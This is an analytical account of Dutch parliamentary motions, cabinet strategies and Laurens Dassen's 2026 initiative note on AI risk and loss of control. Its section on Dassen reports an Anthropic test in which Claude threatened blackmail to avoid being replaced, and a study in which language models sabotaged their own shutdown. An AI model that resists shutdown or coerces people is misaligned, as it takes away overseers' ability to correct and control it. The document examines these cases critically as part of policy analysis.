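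The rejection meant that ministers had no instruction from the House to seek a pause, but it did not oblige them to defend the original timetable in Brussels. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems anyway, through an omnibus law that amended the act. The separate obligations for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to the risk of losing control of advanced AI, had already begun to apply in August 2025, a month before the Dutch vote.

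Of the parties that formed Jetten's cabinet in February 2026, the VVD had voted for the pause, while D66 and the CDA had voted against it. Four days after taking office, the cabinet sent the House the *Geannoteerde agenda informele Telecomraad 23-24 maart 2026* (2026). Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, had made AI one of the priorities of the meeting in Nicosia. The discussion papers were not yet available, so members had to start preparing their questions without knowing exactly what the ministers would discuss. Ministers take no formal decisions at informal meetings. That year, Dassen called for a special EU summit on AI.

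## The 2024 motion on losing control of advanced AI and the international AI strategy

On 14 May 2024 the House adopted a motion that named the risk of people losing control of advanced autonomous systems, which the 2023 motions on AI safety research and AI risks had not mentioned. Jesse Six Dijkstra of NSC, who initiated the motion, also wanted the government to draw up an international AI strategy to counter disruptive systems worldwide. The strategy reached parliament on 3 July 2026, two cabinets later, and does not mention the risk of losing control.

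### The debate of 22 April 2024

Six Dijkstra introduced the motion in a *notaoverleg* on digitalisation, which six members attended. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024), he began with the opportunities of AI and suggested a language model that would help members find their way through parliamentary papers.

He then said that deepfakes and fake news could already do damage in the wrong hands, but that his party worried mostly about the next generations of AI. He described self-learning agents, built into systems everywhere, that people could no longer control because the AI had found a way around the safeguards. He said harm could then come from a lack of control as well as from malicious people, and asked what anyone could still do when the big red off button stopped working.

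This is the central worry of existential-risk researchers, except that it leaves out extinction. It includes a possibility that many politicians leave out, that a system could evade correction even though nobody meant any harm. But most of his examples were about misuse. He said that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of digital vulnerabilities if it received text input, while earlier models could exploit none. He also mentioned malware that adapts to avoid detection, intruders in the emergency alert system NL-Alert, an arms race in drones, and fake video calls from loved ones. Only his example of AI assistants on people's phones, which might slip out of their control with access to camera and location, concerned the problem of switching AI off.

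State secretary Van Huffelen treated his question about infiltrated channels as a cybersecurity question. She pointed to NIS2, the EU's security rules for essential organisations, and to public information campaigns. These measures help keep intruders out, but they help much less with a system that its own operator cannot stop.

### The text of the motion

Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, gave three reasons for their requests:

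1. Most advanced AI development takes place outside the Netherlands and outside Europe.
2. Further developments could disrupt society, for example through automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance or large-scale disinformation campaigns.
3. There is also a risk that people lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems.

Don Ceder belonged to the ChristenUnie and Rajkowski to the VVD. The three members asked the government to identify how AI could threaten society and democracy under the rule of law, and which measures could make the Netherlands more resilient. They also wanted an international AI strategy alongside the existing one for cybersecurity. It would set out the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of "disruptive autonomous systems" worldwide.

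The second request was much more ambitious than the 2023 research motion because it covered the development of AI as well as its use. Read literally, it required Dutch diplomats to seek limits on what American and Chinese companies build, which is similar to the Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty.

The sponsors did not define a disruptive autonomous system. The term could cover an agent that evades its off switch, but it could equally cover armed drones or malware, which Dutch diplomats were already addressing. The sponsors also mentioned loss of control only in the considerations, although they could have asked ministers to deal with it by adding one clause to the request. The motion did not set a deadline.

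### Advice, amendment and vote

Van Huffelen left the decision on the motion to the House. She summarised it as a request to map international AI developments and write a strategy for them, and added that the government was already working hard on international regulation and governance. Her summary left out the part about countering disruptive systems, but nobody corrected her. Six Dijkstra spoke a few minutes later, but about another motion. Her loose summary of the research motion a year earlier had also gone uncorrected.

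Six Dijkstra tabled the motion as number 1151 in file 26643, and the House voted on it as number 1160. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitalisering* (2024), the only change was that Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA had added her signature. The text in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) is the same as in April. The record contains no reason for the addition. Kathmann had chaired the April meeting, and her signature gave the motion a sponsor on the left, though it did not need one to pass.

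Every party except Forum for Democracy, which had three seats, voted for the motion, so the result was 147 to 3 by the usual count of party seats. Even the PVV supported it, seven months after telling the cabinet that it was far too early to restrict the technology. A member could vote for the motion out of concern about Chinese surveillance, Russian disinformation or dependence on American companies, without believing that an AI might ever resist being switched off. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many members shared Six Dijkstra's main worry.

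### The threat analysis

The government considers the first request fulfilled by an analysis that appeared in December 2024 (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The general and military intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security wrote the analysis, whose title translates as "Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence".

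A year after it appeared, ministers summed up its conclusion in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Kabinetsreactie AIV-advies op AI (kunstmatige intelligentie) in het buitenland beleid* (2025): AI will probably strengthen almost every existing threat to the Netherlands. This fits the motion's second reason well, since hostile states and criminals already engage in sabotage, surveillance and disinformation. It fits the third reason less well, because a system that its developers can no longer correct would be a new threat, and one that could arise without a hostile actor.

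The members' first request also asked which measures would make the country more resilient. Berendsen and his colleagues cite only the threat analysis in response to that request.

### Waiting for the strategy

The strategy took much longer. The Schoof cabinet took office seven weeks after the vote, and its foreign minister was Caspar Veldkamp of NSC, Six Dijkstra's party. Members of parliament held a round table on AI diplomacy. Its programme, *Rondetafelgesprek AI diplomatie strategie*, refers to a letter from Veldkamp dated 14 November 2024. The speakers included Ernst Noorman, the ambassador for cyber and security, and several academics who advised the government or the European Commission.

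Two of them knew the debate about international safety research well. Haroon Sheikh had co-written both the WRR report and the first international report on the safety of advanced AI. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist in Delft, represented a network of European scientists who want a "CERN for AI", a shared research centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, completed its own report on 17 June 2025. In a press release, the AIV (2025) expressed concern about the effect of AI on public values and the democratic legal order, and called for a guiding Dutch role in the world. The council had five recommendations, which the cabinet later quoted in full. In short, the Netherlands should:

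- keep the AI Act and the EU's platform laws, use them to curb the power of Big Tech, and help European start-ups grow;
- lead a group of European countries in building an alternative AI capacity, particularly with France and Germany;
- present one consistent position at home and abroad;
- take the lead in existing initiatives at the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD and the United Nations, with attention to transparency, safety and the elimination of the most harmful forms of AI;
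- work with like-minded partners in the global South to protect democracy and human rights.

The fourth recommendation, which deals with the most harmful forms of AI, is the closest to the motion. An AI that nobody can stop would surely be one of those forms, but the council did not name it there. The recommendations are mostly about who controls AI, rather than Six Dijkstra's question of whether anyone would control it.

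By September the strategy still had not appeared. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, then wrote that the government had a blind spot on AI and asked for an independent AI council whose experts would warn of new trends, opportunities and risks. They did not mention loss of control or joint research with other countries.

### The cabinet's reply of 12 December 2025

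Schoof's ministers were already caretakers when they replied to the AIV. They fully endorsed its analysis and announced that they were working on the international AI strategy promised in response to the motion. Nineteen months after the vote, they had not yet decided how ambitious the strategy should be.

The ministers mentioned AGI once, as an example of a breakthrough that the United States and China were each investing heavily to reach first. They were concerned about the balance of power after such a breakthrough and about Europe falling behind, but did not discuss whether whoever got there first could control the technology.

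They replied in more detail on international rules. The Netherlands was promoting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first legally binding international agreement on AI, which obliges countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law against its current and future risks. They also noted that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models. In their view, this showed that European rules could set a standard for companies elsewhere. Barten had seen the same code as a hopeful sign for his treaty.

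The Netherlands had done the most on military AI. According to the reply from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, it initiated the first international summit on responsible military AI in 2023, co-hosted the second, and introduced the first UN resolution on the subject in 2024 and another in 2025. It also chaired the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.

This work fits the motion's request, because autonomous weapons are disruptive autonomous systems. It overlaps only partly with Six Dijkstra's speech. The UN group discusses how international law applies to weapons that armies choose to deploy and whether new agreements are needed, while his speech described general-purpose agents that had escaped their users' control. The ministers also called the prospects for military norms limited, because various geopolitical powers took little notice of them.

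### The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

Van Huffelen had attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Six Dijkstra asked her in the April debate what she took away from it. Six months before the House voted, the Netherlands and other countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also addressed loss of control, in a phrase about control and alignment that later appeared in the preamble of the AI Act.

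A Dutch minister or state secretary also went to the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025 the cabinet was still considering whether to take part in the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In its answer to the recommendation on the global South, the cabinet cited the summits as an example of working with countries there, but did not name any proposal the Netherlands had made at Bletchley Park or in Paris.

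The summits had also changed by then. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, the one in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. A government could have attended all of them without spending much time on safety.

After Bletchley Park, participating countries set up an expert panel for what became the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI's risks. The Netherlands contributed to this work through Sheikh, and the cabinet described his role in the panel as prominent. His WRR report, however, had listed malevolent AI among the myths about AI.

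Two other Dutch experts, Marietje Schaake and Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI. After its report of September 2024, UN member states decided to set up an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

These experts gave the Netherlands access to the best available assessments of extreme risk. But a scientist on an international panel does not speak for the government, and the government does not have to adopt the panel's conclusions.

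### The strategy of July 2026

The Jetten cabinet completed the strategy. Berendsen and colleagues state in their covering letter that it carries out motion 1160. It also fulfils a promise made to Senator Van Rooijen in November 2025. They cite a papal encyclical on protecting people in the age of AI as evidence that the public debate was intensifying.

*De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* is twelve pages long and has three goals. The first is to make Dutch and European AI more competitive, through exports, investment and talent. The second is sovereignty, which means reducing risky dependence on foreign suppliers while securing access to the most advanced models. The third is responsible and safe use.

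The strategy's goal of access to the most advanced models is an awkward fit with the motion it implements, in which the House asked for diplomacy against the development of disruptive systems. A country can reasonably want to use the best models and limit the dangerous ones, but the same model may at some point be both, and the strategy does not specify which goal would then take priority.

In its account of the risks, the cabinet refers to the International AI Safety Report of 2026. The cabinet lists misuse, systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, changes in warfare, and systemic risks such as the energy consumption of data centres and the erosion of human autonomy. It omits loss of control, which the safety report treats as a separate risk from unreliable systems.

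Four plans could nevertheless help to prevent it:

- Evaluation: the Netherlands will seek to join the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which governments cooperate on testing advanced models.
- A Dutch AI safety institute: the cabinet will explore whether one is desirable and feasible.
- Compute governance: together with like-minded countries, it will explore international oversight of powerful AI infrastructure.
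- Agreements: it will work for international arrangements on safe development, access, transparency and crisis response, to reduce the risk of misuse and "uncontrolled escalation".

Compute governance is potentially the most important of these, and it resembles the hardware tracking that the Observatory proposed in 2023. The Netherlands has more influence over compute than over most areas of AI, because ASML builds the machines that make advanced chips, and the cabinet calls the Dutch semiconductor industry indispensable. But the cabinet has promised only to explore the idea, and its stated reasons for doing so are misuse and escalation.

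Under the strategy, the Netherlands will initiate joint research with like-minded countries, defence institutes and companies into the conditions for responsible military AI. The strategy has no comparable plan for research into keeping general-purpose systems under control, and it does not mention a CERN for AI.

### What was left of the sentence on loss of control

| In motion 1160 | In the strategy |
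|---|---|
| Automated cyber sabotage | AI-driven cyberattacks, with plans to detect and limit them internationally |
| Mass surveillance | AI-driven repression by autocratic regimes, which the Netherlands will oppose |
| Large-scale disinformation | A recurring example of misuse |
| People losing their grip on advanced autonomous systems | Systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably |
| Diplomacy against the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems | Agreements on safe development, talks on autonomous weapons, exploration of compute governance |

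The three forms of misuse remained more or less intact, and each fell under an established policy. Dutch diplomats had worked on cybersecurity for a decade, human rights policy could cover surveillance, and the EU already had rules against disinformation. Loss of control fell under no established policy, and it disappeared without anyone having to decide to drop it. The security services looked at threats from adversaries, the AIV at democracy and power, and the economic ministries at competitiveness.

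In the government's defence, it did what the House literally asked by mapping threats and writing a strategy that includes diplomacy on autonomous systems. Shared evaluations or oversight of computing power would also make it harder for a dangerous system to go unnoticed, whatever reason the cabinet gives for them. On this view, the absence of the third consideration matters little.

The wording matters more when officials have to choose which risks to address. Testing whether a model can help a hacker is different from testing whether it hides its behaviour from its supervisors, and an agency with a limited budget will start with the risks named in its instructions. Similarly, negotiators could conclude an agreement on cyberattacks and disinformation without discussing how to switch off an AI system.

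Still, motion 1160 achieved more than the research motion of 2023. Ministers of two cabinets acknowledged it by name, and it led to a published strategy with commitments that members can check. The cabinet has promised to review its goals in light of new technology. It will also report on progress every two years, so the first report should come around mid-2028, when NSC will no longer be in the House.

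## Laurens Dassen's 2026 initiative note and the call for an EU summit on AI

Eight days before the cabinet published its international strategy, Laurens Dassen of Volt submitted an initiative note with seventeen proposals on AI, including a global non-proliferation treaty. The covering letter, Dassen's *Geleidende brief* (2026), is dated 25 June. That same month he called for a special European summit on AI and co-signed a motion for the development of leading models in Europe. He therefore wanted both international limits on the most dangerous systems and more European capacity to build the most capable ones.

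### Counting motions

*Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* opens with a complaint about the House. By Dassen's count of motions in the parliamentary database, members tabled their first three on AI in 2022, out of a record 5,010 motions that year, and have lately averaged around 25 a year. In the same period they tabled 916 on asylum. Forty of the AI motions were mainly about opportunities, and seven of those asked for looser rules. Another 29 expressed concern, but only eight of them asked the government to regulate. Dassen adds that Jetten's coalition agreement mentions AI twice and asylum 31 times.

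The count gives a fair idea of how little time the House spends on AI, though Dassen doesn't say which search terms he used, and motions about "algorithms" may be missing. He leaves out the two motions closest to his subject, the unanimous one on safety research and motion 1160 on losing control of advanced systems. Instead he mentions his own 2023 motion asking each ministry for an impact analysis, which he says Van Huffelen dismissed with a generic letter.

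### Blackmail, potatoes and the off switch

Dassen's main example of losing control is a test by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In his account, Claude had to organise a chief executive's mailbox and found a plan to replace it with another system, as well as e-mails about his affair with his secretary. It threatened to reveal the affair if he switched it off. Dassen writes that Claude was pursuing its objective, as it was designed to do, so this was not a malfunction. In his view, the problem was that it developed a goal nobody had given it, self-preservation, and was willing to act against the user's interests to achieve it. He asks what will happen when people try to switch off an AI that manages the power grid, the financial markets or defence.

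Anthropic invented the company and e-mails used in the test, and set up the situation to see whether a model would do harm to avoid being replaced. The result shows only that a model can resort to blackmail under such conditions. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a real office, and nobody lost control of anything during the test.

He explains the behaviour with the example of an AI that has to count potatoes in a factory. It can work out that it must keep running to finish the count, and will then do everything it can to stop anyone from switching it off. Survival and resources are "instrumental goals", useful for almost any task. Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, which the WRR had retold in 2021, uses the same reasoning.

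Six Dijkstra had asked the House in 2024 what people could do when the off button stopped working. Dassen's note cites a 2025 experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues found that eight of thirteen language models sabotaged their own shutdown. Such sabotage makes a model harder to switch off, whatever the cause. Dassen attributes it to a drive to survive, but a model pursuing only its assigned task might do the same, as his potato example implies.

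Some of Dassen's technical claims are wrong or lack support. He writes that people cannot see what happens inside modern AI partly because models now help to build their successors, but neural networks were hard to interpret long before any of them could do that. He gives no source for his claim that Anthropic's models develop themselves without human supervision, and his reference for self-improving AI is a *Forbes* article about OpenAI. Among the "alarmists" he quotes is the mathematician Claude Shannon, who expected people to become to robots what dogs are to people, but who says in the same quotation that he is cheering for the machines.

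Most of the note's seventy footnotes cite news articles, studies and reports on the harm AI already does. Dassen does not cite Bostrom, Russell or the International AI Safety Report, so a member of parliament who wanted to check his case for extreme risk would have few sources besides Anthropic's test and the shutdown experiment.

### The technology or its owners

Dassen devotes many more pages to power. He sees the people behind the technology as the enemy, not necessarily the technology itself. He includes a table of remarks by American technology executives and describes their world view as contemptuous, distrustful and racist. Some of his figures on dependence need checking. For example, he puts Europe's annual payments to Microsoft at €240 billion, which is close to the company's worldwide revenue in 2025.

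This diagnosis fits poorly with the one about Claude. Europe can reduce a danger that comes from a few American owners by building its own models under its own laws, but a European owner would face the same problem if the danger comes from systems that develop goals nobody gave them. Dassen believes both diagnoses, and many of his proposals address only the danger from American owners.

Dassen attributes most of the risks to general AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and nearly all the social benefits to specialised ones, for instance in drug research or in forecasting food shortages. He wants the government to encourage the specialised systems and regulate the general ones more strictly. The Existential Risk Observatory had made a similar distinction when it exempted narrow systems from its proposed treaty.

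In his chapter on the economy, Dassen writes that governments should even stop AI development when policy cannot keep up with research. This is close to calling for a pause, but it is only half a sentence, and a pause is not among the seventeen proposals he wants the House to decide on.

### A treaty that starts with middle powers

Dassen's first proposal is a worldwide coalition. He argues that AI may come to act autonomously and against the interests of humanity. Developers can move to the country with the weakest rules, so without global agreements the risk of permanent damage to humanity would remain too great. This comes close to the definition of an existential risk and is much more explicit than the single consideration in motion 1160.

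Dassen wants the Dutch cabinet to start with a group of middle-sized countries. He writes that these countries are not taking part in the AI race, so they are not trying to maximise their market share. They would agree on what developers may build, and ban the production and sale of forbidden technologies in their markets. Later they would use their cooperation to bring in the United States and China. Ideally this would lead to a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, led by the EU and enforced by international supervisors.

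Barten's treaty requires the United States and China to sign from the start. Dassen's coalition would be easier to set up, but it could not by itself stop the companies that build the most powerful models. It could put real pressure on them only through the loss of customers in member countries. The comparison with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is also awkward, because that treaty let five states keep their weapons while the others promised not to acquire any. A literal copy would leave American and Chinese models unrestricted. Dassen also doesn't say which systems are too dangerous or who would decide.

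In the list of points for the House, Dassen describes the AI to be banned as AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity. A member could support that wording out of concern about mass surveillance. The passage about permanent damage to humanity appears only in the explanation, much as loss of control appeared only in the considerations of motion 1160.

His second proposal is meant to make such agreements enforceable. No country will limit its own AI, he argues, unless it can check that others are doing the same. He mentions several methods:

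- registers of where the most advanced chips are and who controls them;
- export rules that attach verification to the sale of chips;
- analogue sensors and network monitors at data centres;
- security functions inside the chips.

Together these would let inspectors detect large undeclared clusters, much as inspectors monitor nuclear sites. Dassen thinks the Netherlands can lead because ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that advanced AI chips require. He doesn't mention that other companies design the chips. ASML's position gives the Dutch government influence over who can make them, but the designers would have to build in the security functions.

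The proposal is also weaker in the list of points for the House than in the explanation. The explanation calls for the government to start a research programme in agreement with ASML. The listed point only asks the cabinet to encourage public and private investors to talk to scientists and companies such as ASML, which a minister could do with a few meetings.

The cabinet's plan to explore compute governance appeared eight days after the note, too soon for ministers to have taken the idea from Dassen.

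### The other proposals

A separate proposal for an independent AI council revives an older wish of the House. Another is for a European summit. Dassen would divide the remaining measures between tighter rules for companies and more money for European AI:

| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Zero tolerance on data | Companies that break European data or AI rules, or use products made by breaking them, lose some or all access to the EU market |
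| A public say in big tech | The state takes a golden share in every AI company it supports; government and citizens share a board seat at the largest technology companies |
| Digital expertise | An independent office advises judges, and parliament's research service expands |
| Stricter AI Act | An independent European body checks risk classifications before release; only European start-ups get lighter rules; broader liability rules return; data centres must meet energy standards |
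| Compulsory insurance | AI companies active in the Netherlands must take out cover that depends on safety tests and reporting |
| Criminal liability | Prosecutors can charge individuals for the most serious breaches of AI rules |
| AI tax | Companies that replace workers with AI pay a levy, part of which can fund retraining |
| Financial stress tests | The central bank examines how exposed banks and pension funds are to an AI shock |
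| European procurement | The state considers only European AI for critical digital services |
| Support for ethical AI | The government promises to buy products in advance and gives tax breaks |
| Climate fund | Public money goes to start-ups and large projects that use AI against climate change |
| Public investment | A new investment bank and innovation agency may take risks without having to earn a market return |
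| Computing power | The Netherlands joins the EU's plan for AI "gigafactories" after all |

Insurance and criminal liability have the most to do with safety. Airlines and nuclear plants have to meet safety conditions to get insurance, and those with poor records pay more. Dassen expects the same pressure to work on AI companies. It might work for accidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. It would help less with a catastrophe that has never happened, and an insurer cannot compensate anyone for extinction. He also argues that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, so executives who knowingly ignore safety rules should personally face prosecution.

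For both ideas, he cites papers that The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published in May 2026, a month before the note. He also uses its analysis of the EU code of practice. These references are the clearest sign of outside influence on the note, although they don't show whether the organisation approached him or he found the papers himself. Neither the Observatory nor PauseAI appears in the footnotes, and he gives no source for the methods of checking chips.

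His four demands for the AI Act concern risk classification, relief for start-ups, liability and energy. None concerns the separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, although he complains that a requirement for explicit go/no-go decisions on such models was dropped from the code of practice. An MP worried about Claude could most easily have asked for stricter rules by proposing to strengthen those duties.

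Dassen estimates that a gigafactory in Rotterdam would cost about €600 million and the council about €1 million. A European AI industry would cost Europe €100 billion, partly financed with joint debt. He admits that the full costs are unknown and leaves them to be worked out as the House considers the note.

### The cabinet's answers of 30 June

On 25 June 2026, the date on his note, Dassen asked the cabinet twelve questions in a committee debate on innovation. The agenda, listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag CD van 25 juni 2026* (2026), included the cabinet's letter about the gigafactories. The minister of economic affairs promised written answers by 30 June. In an internal memo, the Ministerie van EZK's *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (2026), civil servants noted that several of the questions came from themes in the initiative note. They advised the state secretary to answer that existing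 forums made an extra summit and new councils unnecessary.

State secretary Aerdts (2026) replied the next day in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*. She wrote that AI was already a regular subject at EU meetings, and named the Telecom Councils, the Digital 9+ group and the European AI Board. She also cited three AI summits planned for a European "innovation month" between 14 October and 17 November. The cabinet therefore saw no need to seek an emergency summit. It also did not want a separate council of ministers for AI, since a ministerial task force on prosperity and the business climate already covered the subject.

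She made a stronger case that there was enough consultation than that it took place at a high enough level. The three standing forums she named bring together ministers or officials responsible for digital policy. Dassen wanted a meeting of heads of government, who can weigh AI against defence, taxes and the EU budget. But the European Council does not adopt laws, so even a successful summit would have produced a declaration or instructions for others to work out.

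Aerdts also corrected part of Dassen's account of the American export ban of 12 June, which barred Anthropic from offering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abroad. Dassen had written in the note that only Americans could still use Mythos. According to Aerdts, Anthropic had suspended access for everyone, including Americans, and the US government had since allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to a group of 100 cybersecurity and infrastructure companies. The cabinet considered the direct effect on Dutch competitiveness small because good alternatives were available, some of them open source.

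She took the effect on cybersecurity more seriously. She expected someone to eventually use a model like Mythos against Dutch interests, and said freely available models were getting closer to such capabilities. Freely available models are also a problem for Dassen's treaty, because even if inspectors can find a large training cluster, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Dassen's twelve questions covered competitiveness, cyber risks, procurement, talent and investment. None was about loss of control, a treaty or the verification of chips. The answers therefore show what the cabinet thought of his economic plans, but not of his most far-reaching proposal.

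### The summit motion, before and after

Dassen didn't accept the answer on the summit. On 30 June he tabled a motion, no. 419, and two days later he replaced it with a milder one, no. 424. Both are in the parliamentary file on the supply of raw materials. Both motions state that the cabinet saw no need for a summit despite rapid developments affecting the economy, security and jobs, and call this an inaccurate reading of events; only the request differs. The table compares *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) with *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026).

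| | No. 419, 30 June | No. 424, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| What the government should do | Make an effort to bring about a summit | Argue for one with António Costa, president of the European Council |
| Kind of meeting | Emergency summit of the European Council | Extra European summit, exclusively on AI |
| When | This summer | No date |
| Subject | Consequences for the economy and society | Consequences for the economy, security and society |
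| Result | Discuss them and take action | None specified |

The second version requires much less. The government could carry it out with one conversation, and Costa could refuse. In July 2023 the House had made a similar request about watermarks, which ministers fulfilled by raising the subject with the Spanish presidency. But the new text is more practical, because Costa, unlike the Dutch prime minister, can convene an extra meeting. The word "exclusively" would also have kept AI from becoming one agenda item among many.

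On the same two days, Dassen changed a demand for an AI tax in the 2027 Tax Plan into a request to study one. Members often weaken a text like this to win over a minister or a hesitant party. It is unclear how the House voted on no. 424 or whether anyone in the cabinet approached Costa.

Neither version mentions loss of control. The added word "security" could include it, but could equally refer to hackers or dependence on American suppliers. In the note, too, Dassen wanted the summit to decide where European law should set standards and which sectors needed heavy investment. His question in committee was about ensuring that investment followed. Leaders could have held the summit he asked for without discussing whether people can switch off an advanced system.

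### Building frontier models while limiting them

Two weeks earlier, on 16 June, Dassen had signed a motion with Klos of D66, the prime minister's party. This was four days after the American export ban and shortly before the EU summit of 18 and 19 June. In *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, Klos and Dassen (2026) argued that access to a strategic technology should not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. They asked the government to take the lead with European partners in improving the conditions for developing leading frontier models, namely computing power, research and talent. The motion (21501-20, no. 2405) contains no safety conditions.

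On 30 June Aerdts wrote that the cabinet would work with European partners to strengthen strategic autonomy in AI, carrying out a motion by Klos, Dassen, Martens-America and El Boujdaini. This was probably no. 2405 with two more signatures. The House had presumably adopted it, since the cabinet was carrying it out.

A country can support both this motion and a treaty, because it can build models up to an agreed limit and help enforce that limit, as Barten's treaty would allow. Europe might also have more influence on the rules if it had its own models. In the note, Dassen also argues for European models on the grounds that only models at least as powerful as the attackers' can defend banks and governments against cyberattacks. He wants Europe to develop its models under stricter rules, with public shareholders and official tests before release.

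Dassen chose middle-sized countries for the coalition because they are not in the race, but nine days earlier he had asked the Netherlands to help Europe enter it. By his figures, the United States has about 100 gigawatts of computing capacity, existing or under way, against less than 10 in Europe. Catching up would require enormous investments, and the governments and companies that made them would have more to lose from a limit. His distinction between general and specialised AI doesn't resolve this conflict, because the motion is explicitly about frontier models, the general systems to which he attributes most of the risk.

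Dassen also asked the cabinet on 25 June whether it would talk to companies such as Anthropic about coming to the Netherlands and Europe. His note of the same date describes Anthropic as the maker of Claude, which engaged in blackmail, and of a model that found thousands of vulnerabilities. Having the company in Europe would make it easier to supervise, but Dassen's question was part of a list about catching up. Aerdts answered that the Dutch investment agency regularly spoke with such companies.

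A gigafactory would have been a good place to combine the two aims. Dassen could have made Dutch funding conditional on installing the sensors and network monitors he wants for the treaty, which would have tested them on a European cluster before he asked Washington or Beijing to accept them. Instead, his conditions for the site are plenty of space and alternative energy sources.

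## Proposals for an AI council and an AI safety institute

Dassen's initiative note proposed an AI council, which members of the House had been requesting in various forms for more than three years. They first asked for a coordination centre, which the House voted down, then for a rapid response team and later for an advisory council. In September 2026 Dassen also asked for an AI safety institute. By November 2026 the cabinet had only promised to examine whether to found it.

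### The coordination centre of March 2023

*Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023; 26643, no. 996) asked the government to set up a centre that the WRR had recommended in its 2021 report, and to report back soon. The centre would have brought policy departments, supervisors and executive agencies into regular contact, pooled their knowledge, identified opportunities and risks, and helped prepare legislation. It would mostly have connected people who already worked for the government, and the motion did not ask for any AI researchers.

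Adriaansens, who advised against the motion, told the Tweede Kamer that the government was already strengthening cooperation in three ways:

- Within the cabinet, a state secretary coordinated digitalisation, and a new committee of civil servants helped prepare advice for ministers.
- At the Dutch data protection authority (AP), a new department collected signals about algorithms from different sectors and could pass them on to ministries.
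- In the Netherlands AI Coalition, more than 500 companies, research institutions, civil society organisations and public bodies worked together.

The civil servants answered to the ministers they advised, and the coalition included companies with an interest in the outcome. The AP was independent, but its new department dealt with problems in sectors that used AI, not with what the newest models could do. Van Weerdenburg replied that existing organisations could run the centre, provided that somebody outside the ministry set the pace. Adriaansens promised only to monitor whether the structure worked.

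The House rejected the motion on 4 April 2023. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the coalition parties VVD, D66, CDA and ChristenUnie voted against it, as did Forum for Democracy. Every other group supported it, from the Socialist Party to the PVV. Counted by party seats, the result was 68 in favour and 82 against. The vote split almost entirely between coalition and opposition, so the minister's advice may have mattered as much as views on the centre itself.

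### The rapid response team of October 2023

Six months later, on 18 October 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, whose parties had voted against the centre, tabled motion 1075, citing the same WRR recommendation. They noted that the United States, Canada, Spain, France, Germany and Belgium had had a central advisory structure for some time. Van Huffelen had written in *NRC* on 6 September that she would start work on a "rapid response team" of experts from inside and outside government, who would keep track of the latest technology, respond quickly and preferably look ahead.

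The two members wanted the team to be independent and in place by the first quarter of 2024. Unlike the coordination centre, it would have studied the technology itself. The members also asked the government to use existing multidisciplinary working groups as much as possible. This would have saved time and money but made it harder for the team to be independent of the ministries.

The idea then shifted towards an advisory council. In January 2024 the cabinet listed the motions it had wholly or partly answered, including a request by the same two members to investigate whether the country needed an advisory body on AI. This may have been a milder version of motion 1075. Written questions published by the Tweede Kamer in early 2024 refer to a plan for an AI advisory council. One party liked the idea of a council as a knowledge centre, but thought discussions about values and ethics belonged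 in the House. It asked what powers the council would have and which subjects it would cover.

The same party found the cabinet's ideas about artificial general intelligence too vague and asked whether the cabinet was working on a strategy for it. An expert team like the one Van Huffelen had described could have helped answer that question.

### The AI council and the experts' appeal

On 29 September 2025, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra tabled motion 1403 in a debate on the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy. They wanted a council of independent experts that would advise on the opportunities and risks of AI on its own initiative. No such council existed by then.

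The responsible minister advised against the motion, which under the rules of November 2024 meant that the minister objected to its content. The House adopted it anyway. A memo from the Dutch central government (Rijksoverheid) lists it among eight motions that the House adopted against the minister's advice and that the minister had to address in a letter to the House.

Members had several advisory bodies to choose from. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* shows that they also voted on adding experts in digital inclusion and human rights to the digitalisation strategy's council. A minister could therefore argue that the government did not need another council, though the strategy's council would cover many subjects besides AI.

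On 21 January 2026, more than fifty professors and other experts again called for the AI council in a petition to Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks to form a new coalition. Marleen Huysman of VU Amsterdam and several colleagues started the petition. According to VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026), the signatories wanted the coalition agreement to include the council and urged the parties to comply with the motions the House had already adopted. They wrote that the Netherlands still had no central advisory structure like those in Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Belgium.

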